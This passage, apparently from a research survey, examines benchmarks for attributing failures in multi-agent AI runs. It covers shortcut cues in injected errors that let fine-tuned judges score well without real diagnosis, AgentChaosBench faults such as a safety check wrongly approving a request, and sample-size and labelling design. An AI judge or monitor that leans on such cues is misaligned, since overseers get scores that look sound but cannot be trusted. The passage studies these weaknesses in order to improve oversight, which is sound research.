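Aegis and Who&When Pro include coordination errors, but they have to assign each one to an agent. To inject "withholds information" into the headcount run, a model could make the searcher leave out the date of its article. In a natural run, the date might go missing because no prompt made any agent responsible for passing it on. A researcher could imitate that by deleting a sentence from a prompt before the run starts. The known cause would then be in the system's configuration, which can't be recorded in a benchmark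 whose labels consist of an agent and a step.

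## Whether injected errors test diagnosis

An injected error comes with a known label, but a judge may find it without understanding the run. In the changed headcount run, the searcher reports 4,100 at step 2, although the article it opened at step 1 gives 4,600. A judge that compares the two steps has diagnosed the failure. But suppose the model that writes the false reports tends to begin them with "As noted earlier". A judge could then pick out step 2 by that phrase, without reading step 1, and get the same score.

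Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for shortcuts of this kind in Who&When Pro, AFTraj and Aegis. They distinguish cross-step checks, which compare the faulty step with the rest of the run, from surface cues, which are anything else that predicts the label. Zhao and colleagues had already found a shortcut in CatchBench. According to Xu and Gao, a rule that ignores the contents of an agent's configuration predicts failure perfectly on one of CatchBench's six data sources.

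The abstract of *Who&When Pro* calls its labels "golden labels". The audit does not dispute that they are correct, but a correct label can still be easy to guess.

### Four tests

Input restriction means giving a simple program only part of a run and checking whether it can still predict the label. Most of the programs in the audit score each step separately and pick the highest:

predicted step = the step *t* with the highest *s*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *T*)

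Here *x*ₜ is the text of step *t*, *T* is the number of steps, and *s* is the program's score. The result is the share of runs, on tasks the program was not trained on, in which it picks the labelled step. In the headcount run, the program could read the searcher's report but not compare it with the article. If it still reliably chose step 2, the error could be found without that comparison.

A cue can exist without any judge using it. The test of cue following therefore moves the cue, leaves the error where it is, and checks whether the judge's answer moves too. If "As noted earlier" moved to step 3, a judge that relied on the phrase would start to blame the checker. The follow rate covers only runs where the judge originally chose the step with the cue:

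follow rate = answers that move to the cue's new step / answers originally at its old step

Xu and Gao also record the change in accuracy, because a judge that loses its cue may simply start guessing.

Residual accuracy is a judge's accuracy on the runs where the cue points to the wrong step. For example, Who&When Pro includes 168 runs of an agent that searches videos, and always guessing the final step finds 123 of the errors. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the other 45, a residual accuracy of 60%. That sounds good, but it also missed 39 of the 123 errors that the guess finds, so overall it did worse than the guess. The full comparison is

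judge's accuracy − cue's accuracy = gains − losses

where gains are the share of runs that only the judge gets right and losses are the share that only the cue gets right.

The last test, aggregation, recalculates the scores from the same answers with a different mix of failures or a different measure. If one judge is better on injected errors and another on natural ones, which judge scores higher depends on the mix.

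### Finding the error from one step

The strongest results come from ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks, and smolagents, a general agent framework. These two are the only text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning at each step. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that counts the words and word pairs in a single step and gives more weight to rare ones.

| What the classifier could read | ALFAgent, 311 runs | smolagents, 3,276 runs |
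|---|---|---|
| All text in the step | 100% | 91.9% |
| Reasoning only | 100% | 95.2% |
| Everything except the reasoning | 21.2% | 72.1% |

GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors. In smolagents, just over half of the runs have the error at the final step, but the classifier also found 90.8% of the errors at earlier steps.

Some of the wording makes the injection obvious. In the 53 ALFAgent runs where the injected error is a loop, the reasoning usually starts with "Repetitive loop". In seven of them the error is at step 1, before the agent has done anything, and the reasoning starts with "No prior actions to repeat". That sounds more like a reply to the injected instruction than an agent thinking about its task. Deleting such phrases and retraining the classifier lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%. Many of its most useful words were ordinary ones, such as "already",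 "so" and "now".

Other steps contain a mistake that a careful reader could recognise, sometimes without any context. In one run, an agent that needs a cellphone decides to use a CD instead, because both are small handheld media devices. In another, the agent declares that the book it needs "has been accounted for", although it was still searching for the book in the previous step. The classifier found both errors. Xu and Gao acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of its success comes from plainly stated mistakes and how much from traces of the injection. Plainly stated mistakes make a benchmark easy, whereas traces of the injection make it misleading.

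Judges that were only prompted, not trained on these labels, did not seem to use the wording cue. GPT-4.1 found 8 of the 53 loop errors (15%), compared with 175 of the 257 other errors (68%). Rewording the faulty step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both well within chance.

### Where the reasoning stops

ALFAgent has a second cue, caused by how the pipeline restarts a run. After the injected step, the agent continues to act but its reasoning fields are empty. In 310 of the 311 runs, the error is therefore the last step with any reasoning, and a judge can find it without reading that reasoning.

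To move this cue, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a sentence of reasoning for every empty field after the error, so the reasoning continued to the final step. They tested two prompted judges and two small models fine-tuned on ALFAgent's labels. They fine-tuned each small model twice and always tested it on tasks that were not in its fine-tuning data.

| Judge | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
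|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

On the original runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but with the extra reasoning it found almost nothing. The prompted judges lost at most nine points, while the fine-tuned ones lost 31 to 99.

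The wording of the added sentences is unlikely to explain all of the judges' loss, because the word classifier, which cannot detect where reasoning stops, lost only nine points on the same runs. When Xu and Gao instead filled each empty field with the same generic sentence, the fine-tuned judges lost between 1 and 59 points. Adding that sentence to every step before the error did not lower the scores of the two fine-tuned models they tested. The judges had evidently learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

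The follow rate would not have shown this, because at most 26 of a fine-tuned judge's 310 answers at the old stopping point moved to the new one. Most of the answers that became wrong moved to other late steps.

Even with the extra reasoning, the larger model did better than it had before fine-tuning, so it had learned something besides the stopping point, possibly the wording of the errors.

### Injected and natural failures in AFTraj

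AFTraj, also called AFTraj-2K, is better for comparing the two kinds of failure because it contains both 728 injected and 386 natural failures. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built it in *AgentForesight* to train a judge that monitors a run in progress. After each turn, the judge either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names the faulty turn.

The official test has 108 injected and 55 natural failures. Xu and Gao scored each method on its first alarm. Their word classifier again processed one turn at a time, while their probe was a simple classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internal activity as that model processed the run so far.

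| Method | Natural | Injected | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Word classifier | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Probe | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of the 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. Their tie depends entirely on the mix. If *w* is the share of injected failures, then

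word classifier's lead in points = 17.6 × *w* − 34.5 × (1 − *w*)

GPT-4.1 and the word classifier tie at *w* = 66.3%, the share of injected failures in the test. With equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4.1 would lead by 8.5 points. With 90% injected failures, the word classifier would lead by 12.4. The ranking of the probe and DeepSeek V4 Pro reverses at 63.0%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 92%, so we cannot tell from the test which of them is better. The failures in a developer's own system are all natural, so for most practical purposes the scores on natural failures are the relevant ones.

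However, the injected and natural failures come from different mixes of tasks. All 37 coding failures in the test are injected, while 46 of the 68 failures on general agent tasks are natural. Among those 68, the word classifier scored 36.4% on injected failures and 23.9% on natural ones. This gap is much smaller than before, and its confidence interval includes zero.

Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 failures from the general tasks alone. They trained one classifier on the words of each turn and another on its structure, meaning the agent's role, the position and length of the turn, and whether it contained certain markers. Words were more useful than structure for injected errors (64.2% against 44.6%) but less useful for natural errors (58.1% against 63.1%). Injected errors therefore have recognisable wording even when the type of task is the same.

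The 63.1% also shows that natural failures have cues of their own, possibly because the language models that labelled them tended to blame the same roles at similar points in a run. Shared habits among language models could also explain some of GPT-4.1's lead on the natural failures. Checking either possibility would require human labels.

### Blaming every agent in Aegis

Aegis asks which agents in a run were faulty, and its problem is the choice of measure. Micro-F1 is the F1 score for all runs pooled together, calculated from precision (the share of accusations that are right) and recall (the share of faulty agents found):

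F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Exact set of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame every agent | 37.8% | 70.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 20.7% |

Blaming every agent scores nearly as high as GPT-4.1 on micro-F1, although it doesn't help a developer find the fault. The gap is 19 points when a judge must name exactly the right set of agents. That standard is severe, since a judge that finds two of three faulty agents gets no credit, but it penalizes blaming agents that made no error.

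Blaming every agent should give 100% recall, but it falls short because some names in the labels don't match the names in the conversation, often only because of capitalization or stray spaces. After Xu and Gao corrected these mismatches, GPT-4.1 led by 4.3 points on micro-F1 and 19.5 on exact sets.

### How far the audit reaches

The results for ALFAgent and smolagents provide little direct evidence about teams of agents. Five other text systems in Who&When Pro are multi-agent, and their runs add up to exactly the 1,750 that *CoEvo-RSI* counts as multi-agent, so ALFAgent and smolagents must be single-agent systems. The multi-agent runs have no separate reasoning field at each step, so their reasoning cannot stop at the error in the same way. Xu and Gao did not test whether the wording of a single message reveals the error in those runs.

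They did test position on every text system, by always guessing the last step or always the second-last, whichever worked better for that system. Their counts imply that this finds 45% of the errors in the multi-agent runs. In the Magentic-One runs, 56% of the errors are at the last step, where they have no later consequences to confuse a judge. By contrast, *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) found that the natural errors labelled in Who&When mostly come early in a run.

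Together, these shortcuts would find about 79% of the errors in all 6,257 text runs, with the word classifier applied to ALFAgent and smolagents and the position guess to the other six systems. When Jin and colleagues trained judges on four fifths of these runs and tested them on the rest, the ASCon model scored 82.7% and their own method, ReCast, scored 91.4%. The two models may not have used the shortcuts, but a judge could get most of either score without comparing any steps.

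Some of the cues look easy to remove. A pipeline could make ALFAgent keep recording its reasoning after the injection and place errors where natural ones tend to occur. Deleting the reasoning would be a poor solution, because GPT-4.1's accuracy on ALFAgent fell to 15.1% without it. Wording is harder to remove as a cue. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the reasoning at the faulty step, the original word classifier still found 273 of 285 errors.

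The audit leaves out TracerTraj and CORRECT-Error, whose model-written errors may have similar cues.

### Training on created failures, testing on natural ones

If judges learn cues from created failures, they should do much worse on natural ones. *ASCon* tests this. The first three judges in the table were trained on TracerTraj, which mixes injected errors with natural failures labelled by replay, and then tested against the human labels in Who&When without further training. StepFinder, like ASCon, is a small model built for this task.

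| Judge | Step accuracy on TracerTraj | Step accuracy on Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| ASCon | 63.3% | 20.1% |
| StepFinder | 52.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 31.5% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 32.7% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no training on TracerTraj but still scored ten points lower on Who&When, so Who&When is probably harder. But ASCon dropped 43 points and StepFinder 34, and both ended slightly below DeepSeek. A model fine-tuned on Aegis showed the same pattern when naming faulty agents. Its micro-F1 fell from 86.6% to 31.8%, while DeepSeek's fell from 73.4% to 48.1%.

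The fine-tuned Qwen model is an exception. It lost just four points and finished ahead of DeepSeek, though by only nine of 184 runs. Training on created failures evidently does not have to make a judge unreliable.

*ASCon* also reports that adding the ASCon model's predictions to DeepSeek's prompt raised DeepSeek's accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%. Some of this gain may have nothing to do with ASCon, because the new prompt also numbered every step, which the original prompt apparently did not. Ma and colleagues found that numbering the steps was enough to more than double GPT-4o's accuracy. The result is therefore not clear evidence that something useful carries over from created failures.

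Other results are harder to interpret because they do not isolate the effect of injection. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on injected errors in maths runs. The model found 73% of injected errors in new runs, while GPT-4o mini found between 11% and 16% with two kinds of prompt. Who&When had too few natural labels for fine-tuning, and they did not test the model on it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on both AFTraj and Who&When when each judge saw only the run so far. They trained their judge on injected and natural failures together, so either could explain the result.

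The most direct comparison is between two papers that tested on nearly the same Who&When runs. In one, Jin and colleagues trained ASCon and StepFinder on 1,496 natural failures, labelled mostly by a vote of three language models.

| Model | Training data | Short runs (CaptainAgent) | Long runs (Magentic-One) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 23.8% | 12.1% |
| ASCon | Natural failures | 26.3% | 21.8% |
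| StepFinder | TracerTraj | 25.4% | 5.2% |
| StepFinder | Natural failures | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Natural training data made little difference on the short runs but helped both models on the long ones, by roughly six to eight runs out of 58. This fits the idea that injected errors teach a judge too little about long, messy failures. But the natural failures came from the same systems as the runs in Who&When, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, working on the same public question sets. The models may have done better because they had been trained on Magentic-One runs on similar questions.

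## What a larger benchmark would need to cover

A larger benchmark needs more runs, more varied failures and better labels. The specification below starts from the gaps in the existing datasets.

| Part | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Teams with fixed roles, teams generated for each task, and agents working in parallel | A judge that suits one orchestrator may fail on another |
| Runs | At least five task domains of similar size, including a specialised field | One large domain can otherwise decide the overall score |
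| Runs | Lengths from under ten steps to several hundred | Success on short logs says little about long ones |
| Runs | Coordination failures, some with no single faulty step | Labels that name one agent and one step leave these out |
| Runs | Screenshots, images and recordings as well as text | A text log cannot show that an agent misread a chart |
| Runs | Current models from several developers | One model's habits would otherwise dominate the errors |
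| Runs | Successful runs | Nobody can measure false alarms without them |
| Records | Every agent's full input | A reader has to tell a mistake from a bad instruction that an agent followed |
| Records | Tool calls with their results and their start and end times | Parallel actions have no single order |
| Records | An environment that can restart a run from any step | Replay can test what annotators have to guess |
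| Labels | A written definition, with rules for checkers and faulty instructions | The same run can otherwise get several different labels |
| Labels | Independent extra labels on a known, random share of runs | Their agreement shows how far to trust the other labels |
| Labels | A reason and a better action for each error | Readers can see which correction the annotator had in mind |
| Labels | An "undetermined" option | A forced choice hides guesses among sound labels |

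The benchmark should have two "undetermined" labels, one for runs whose logs lack the evidence and one for runs with several defensible answers. More logging would help with the first but not the second. Both kinds of run should stay in the dataset, because a judge that labels them "undetermined" is more useful to a developer than one that guesses.

A larger benchmark would need to cover several models, as *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing LLM judges on agents' work, already does. *Counsel* uses agents from different model families and sizes so that one kind of agent does not dominate the failures. All of its agents run on open-weight models, however, and a benchmark for developers would also need the closed models that many of them use.

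### Successful runs and false alarms

A larger benchmark needs to include successful runs, because a judge that always reports an error isn't penalised for it on a dataset of only failures. On successful runs, such a judge would send developers looking for faults that don't exist. Estimating a false-alarm rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 successful runs.

Annotators also have to read successful runs, because a run can contain errors and still reach the right answer. In one run that Huang and colleagues describe in *Annotrace*, a coordinator asks a worker for notable American character actors, and the worker spends eight search cycles on two unhelpful answers. Later, another worker has to check whether a man called Bill McCutcheon is an actor. Its reasoning concludes that he is a software engineer, but it answers "yes", and the team correctly gives his name as the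 final answer. A judge that flags the contradictory check has found a real mistake and should not be scored as raising a false alarm. Each successful run therefore needs a label for whether it contains an error and, if so, whether any agent repaired it.

### Checking that a restart is faithful

It is hard to save a run so that it restarts properly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued each copy with a fixed script. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

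The saved states left out the current position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. The final result was the same in all 24 states, so checking only final answers would have missed the problem.

This test did not use a language model, so it does not show how much such differences would change agents' behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer and Who&When Pro, reports how closely its restored runs match the originals. A new benchmark could publish that figure. For agents whose outputs vary, this would mean restarting runs without correction and comparing their success rate with that of uninterrupted runs.

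### How many runs

The standard formula for the number of runs, *n*, is

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected accuracy, *d* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an accuracy near 25%, roughly what the better methods reach on long runs, a margin of three points requires

1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.03² ≈ 800 runs

A benchmark covering five systems, each working in five domains, would have 25 groups of 800 runs, or 20,000 runs in total. If three annotators each spent half an hour on every run, the labelling would take 30,000 hours, about 31 times the estimated total for LongRCA Bench. Accepting a margin of five points would reduce this to about 290 runs per group, or roughly 7,200 runs and 10,800 hours, still more than any existing project took.

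Few users need a precise score for every combination of system and domain. With five systems, five domains and 60 runs for each combination, the benchmark would have 1,500 runs. Each system and each domain would have 300 runs, enough for a margin of error of about five points either way. The margin for the whole benchmark would be about two points. Scores for single combinations would be imprecise, with a margin of eleven points.

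Comparing two judges requires a separate sample-size calculation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models' scores, includes a function for the number of items needed to detect a given gap with 80% probability. By the usual approximation, detecting the gap between 25% and 30% accuracy with that probability takes about 1,250 runs if the judges' successes are unrelated, or about 630 if exactly one judge is right in only 20% of runs. The 1,500-run benchmark could therefore detect a five-point gap overall. On a single system, with 300 runs, the gap would have to be about seven points even in the more favourable case.

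These figures assume that every run adds independent information, which is not true of repeated failures on the same task. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on a set of school maths problems made from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2. The usual correction multiplies the required number of runs by the design effect:

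design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how similar the results on one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for problems from the same maths template but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Suppose the 300 runs of one system come from 30 tasks, with ten failed runs each. The runs then contain as much information as 39 independent runs if ρ is 0.74, and as much as 225 if it is 0.037.

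Neither value comes from judges looking for errors, so a project would need a pilot to estimate its own. Qiu found that a small pilot can be enough. On the programming benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical effect for new ones to within 3%, except when all the tasks came from one repository. Keeping one failure per task is safest, but 1,500 failures would then need 1,500 tasks, and GAIA's validation set has only 165.

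### Splitting 1,000 hours

At half an hour per reading, 1,000 hours produce 2,000 labels. The table shows what different ways of splitting those labels would yield under the crude model of the LongRCA Bench students, in which each annotator is right 63% of the time and wrong answers never match.

| Labels per run | Runs | Margin at 25% accuracy | Runs where at least two people chose the same step |
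|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | ±1.9 points | None |
| 2 | 1,000 | ±2.7 points | About 400 |
| 3 | 667 | ±3.3 points | About 465 |
| 2, plus a third if they disagree | 770 | ±3.1 points | About 540 |
| 5 | 400 | ±4.2 points | About 375 |

The margins are based on all the runs and don't account for labelling errors. Calling in a third annotator only after a disagreement yields the most confirmed labels. Real annotators would probably confirm fewer, because disagreements cluster in difficult runs, where a third annotator is also less likely to resolve them. Testing judges only on the confirmed runs would therefore leave out many of the hardest ones.

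Single labels give the most runs, but they provide no measure of their own reliability, which a reader needs to interpret the scores.

A mixed design can provide both. One annotator labels all 1,500 runs, and a second independently labels 300 of them, with 12 chosen at random from each group. If the two disagree as often as the students did, about 180 of the 300 will need a third reading. That makes about 1,980 labels, which would take about 990 hours. The 300 pairs would be enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about 5.5 percentage points, and anyone using the benchmark could adjust the scores for disagreement. I don't expect the adjustment to be exact, but it is better than treating every label as correct.

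Research on rating tasks supports spending most of the labelling budget on more runs, rather than more annotators per run, when the aim is a single accuracy score. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations that split a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. Adding items helped most when the score compared a model with the majority vote, while adding raters, often to more than ten per item, helped most when the aim was to capture the range of opinion. With the right split, about 1,000 ratings could be enough.

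Their data consisted mainly of judgements about toxic or offensive language, which take far less time than reading an agent's log and have only a few possible answers. At ten readings per run, the 1,000 hours would cover only 200 runs. Anyone who wants to study disagreement itself could collect ten readings per run on a small subset.

The number of annotators also matters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied comments rated in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. When their simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for a reliable comparison of accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Similarly, if three people label an entire benchmark, the labels reflect those three people's habits, however many runs they read. It would be better to spread the work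 over more annotators and publish an anonymous identifier with each label, so that later users can check whether a result depends on one person's labels.

### Natural failures for testing, injected ones for training

Even 1,500 natural failures would be a small training set, with few examples of anything rare. A kind of coordination error that causes 1% of failures would appear about 15 times. Injection can produce hundreds of examples, so a practical benchmark would reserve the expert-labelled natural failures for testing and use a much larger injected set for training and for checking how judges handle rare errors.

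A balanced subset of a large benchmark may be enough for a preliminary comparison of methods. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods' scores on the 200 runs of LongRCA-Mini with their scores on the full benchmark, giving the five task sources equal weight in both. The scores differed by 1.7 points on average and 3.8 at most, though the comparison used only one sample and one underlying model.

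The injected set needs quality control of its own. For CatchBench, Zhao and colleagues set five conditions:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No simple rule can find it from traces of how the researchers made it.
3. Runs with and without the fault are otherwise similar.
4. The label does not depend on any detector's output.
5. People confirm that the fault is real.

Neither of the paper's two injected sets met all the conditions. In the first, the edit broke a regular pattern in the log, so a simple rule could find every fault. The second avoided that problem, but the evidence on the first three conditions was inconclusive, and people had not yet validated either set. One type of fault could be injected at only 16 places in 660 runs, all within six runs, while another could be injected at 2,077. A large dataset can therefore contain very few examples of the fault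 a researcher wants to study.

The benchmark's builders should run cue tests like Xu and Gao's before release, while they can still change the pipeline. They should also put all runs on one task in the same split. *CoEvo-RSI* went further and checked for identical or highly similar runs across training and test data.

The benchmark should report results on the two parts separately, because the mix of failures could otherwise determine which judge scores highest, as it does in AFTraj. The score on injected failures can still show which kinds of error a judge misses.

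### Labels age

Labelled runs may stop resembling what current systems do, even though their labels remain correct. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) reports that when agents using Gemini 2.5 carried out security tasks, most failures happened before the agent had observed the state of the system it was working on. On the same benchmark, agents using Gemini 3.7 usually got that far but often failed afterwards. A judge that had learned to look for the Gemini 2.5 failures would look in the wrong part of the Gemini 3.7 logs.

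*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a similar shift in language models used on their own. Newer models no longer made some categories of error at all, and their remaining failures were in increasingly specialised scientific topics. If agents follow the same pattern, annotators will need more expertise with each generation of models, and half an hour per run may no longer be enough.

The obvious remedy is rolling collection, in which the builders add new failures on a schedule. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses a version of this, releasing its tasks in numbered waves of 300 and reporting each score with its wave number. Each wave is meant to be harder than the last, so a lower score on a later wave does not necessarily mean a worse agent. A failure benchmark could account for the change in difficulty by running a few unchanged judges on both the old and the new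 wave.

Keeping a benchmark up to date is expensive. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a set of questions for search agents, has updates planned only once a year, partly because generating questions costs too much to do more often. Labelling the errors in 300 failures, with two readings of each and a third when the first two disagree, would take about 390 hours. That looks feasible once a year for a well-funded group, but not every month.

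### Keeping some labels private

Once labels are public, a model may be trained on them and recall a label instead of working it out. *CoArena* (2026), which compares agents on tasks that users submit, counts a task as contaminated if it existed before the later of the two agents' training cutoffs. For a judge, the relevant date is when the log and its label became public. An old task is less of a problem if the failed run is new, although a judge that has memorized the task's answer still has an advantage.

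Another protection is to keep part of the data private. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for construction finance, plans to publish 711 tasks and hold back 303. The private tasks will be scored on the benchmark's own servers and refreshed every quarter, and a gap between public and private scores will be treated as a sign of contamination. With sets of that size and accuracy near 25%, the gap would have a margin of error of about six points, so the comparison would detect serious leakage but not a small amount.

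Keeping data private prevents outsiders from checking the labels, which is especially a problem for error labels. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes private testing as a black box that depends on a trusted third party. Outsiders found many of the doubtful labels in Who&When by rereading its public logs. A reasonable compromise is to keep each wave of data private while it is in use, then publish it with every annotator's labels and reasons when the next wave replaces it.

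### Logs from real use

The most realistic failures are in the logs of systems people use at work, but these logs may contain customers' messages, passwords and internal documents. The records that make labels more reliable also increase the privacy risk, since an agent's full input may include an entire email thread, and replay may need a copy of the company's database. Removing sensitive details can also remove the evidence of an error. If someone deleted the dates from the headcount run, annotators could not tell that the searcher had used the wrong year.

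*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses what a company knows about its users without publishing their sessions. Its mix of tasks matches internal categories of use, but each task comes from a real code change or business scenario, rewritten as an informal request. A failure benchmark could run agent teams on tasks like these and label the resulting failures.

This would make the tasks more realistic, but probably not the conversations. Real users leave out information, change their minds and answer questions badly, all of which can cause other failures. A company could check for these by having its staff label a sample of real failures and publishing only how often each kind occurred. Large differences from the benchmark's rates would show which kinds of failure the recreated tasks were missing.

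### Two recent attempts

Two datasets from 2026 meet different parts of the specification. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 270 natural failures by agents that work with images. In 163 of them, the agent acts in a simulated home, and in the other 107 it operates a computer through its screen.

Zhao and colleagues judged that 145 of the 270 runs need visual evidence, such as screenshots. In one computer run, the agent misreads a grade of B on a reimbursement form as A at step 26. It then applies the full allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and enters an amount that is too high at step 83. The agent's text mentions only grade A, so an annotator needs the screenshot to see the mistake.

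Their results also show that judges make limited use of the images. On those 145 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.2 out of 100 for locating the error, with partial credit for near misses, and 37.0 without any images. Its accuracy at naming the kind of mistake fell further, from 36.6% to 29.0%.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentChaosBench, which places faults in the software around the agents. A tool might fail or respond 15 seconds late, a message might go to the wrong agent, or a safety check might approve a request it should block. The judge sees telemetry, meaning the timing, status and content that monitoring software records for each call. The benchmark has five multi-agent applications with five inputs each, and runs every input once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, for a total of 275 runs, 25 of them fault-free.

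| Requirement | Fine-MFA | AgentChaosBench |
|---|---|---|
| Team structures | No, single agents | Five teams with fixed roles, one of which drafts chapters in parallel |
| Short and very long runs | Yes, medians of 11 and 167 steps | Partly, from tens to hundreds of log entries |
| Coordination failures | No | Yes, but injected |
| Several kinds of input | Text and images | Text |
| Runs without a failure or fault | No | 25 |
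| Restarting from the middle | Yes, just before the error | No, whole runs only |
| Independent human labels | Two per run, merged after discussion | No, the injected fault is the label |
| "Undetermined" option | No | No |

The 25 fault-free runs in AgentChaosBench were useful for exposing false alarms. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, classified only one of them as normal, while Qwen3-14B classified 24 as normal. But with so few runs, Qwen3-14B's actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%.

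Naming the fault was much harder. The best judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro, chose the right type in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. When a safety check had wrongly approved a request, it included the right fault in its first three guesses in only one of 25 runs. The log records only an approval, and a judge that does not know the policy cannot tell that the approval was wrong. Giving other judges the fault-free run for comparison did not help with this fault either.

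AgentChaosBench is still far from being a test of failure attribution. Zhang and colleagues checked that the faults left a signal in the log, but not that they made the run fail, and all the agents used the same 9-billion-parameter model. The 250 faulty runs come from only 25 inputs, so they carry less information than 250 independent runs would. The fixed delay of about 15 seconds could also serve as a cue. Zhang and colleagues left a rule-based detector for future work, and it would be worth trying one before training a judge on these runs.
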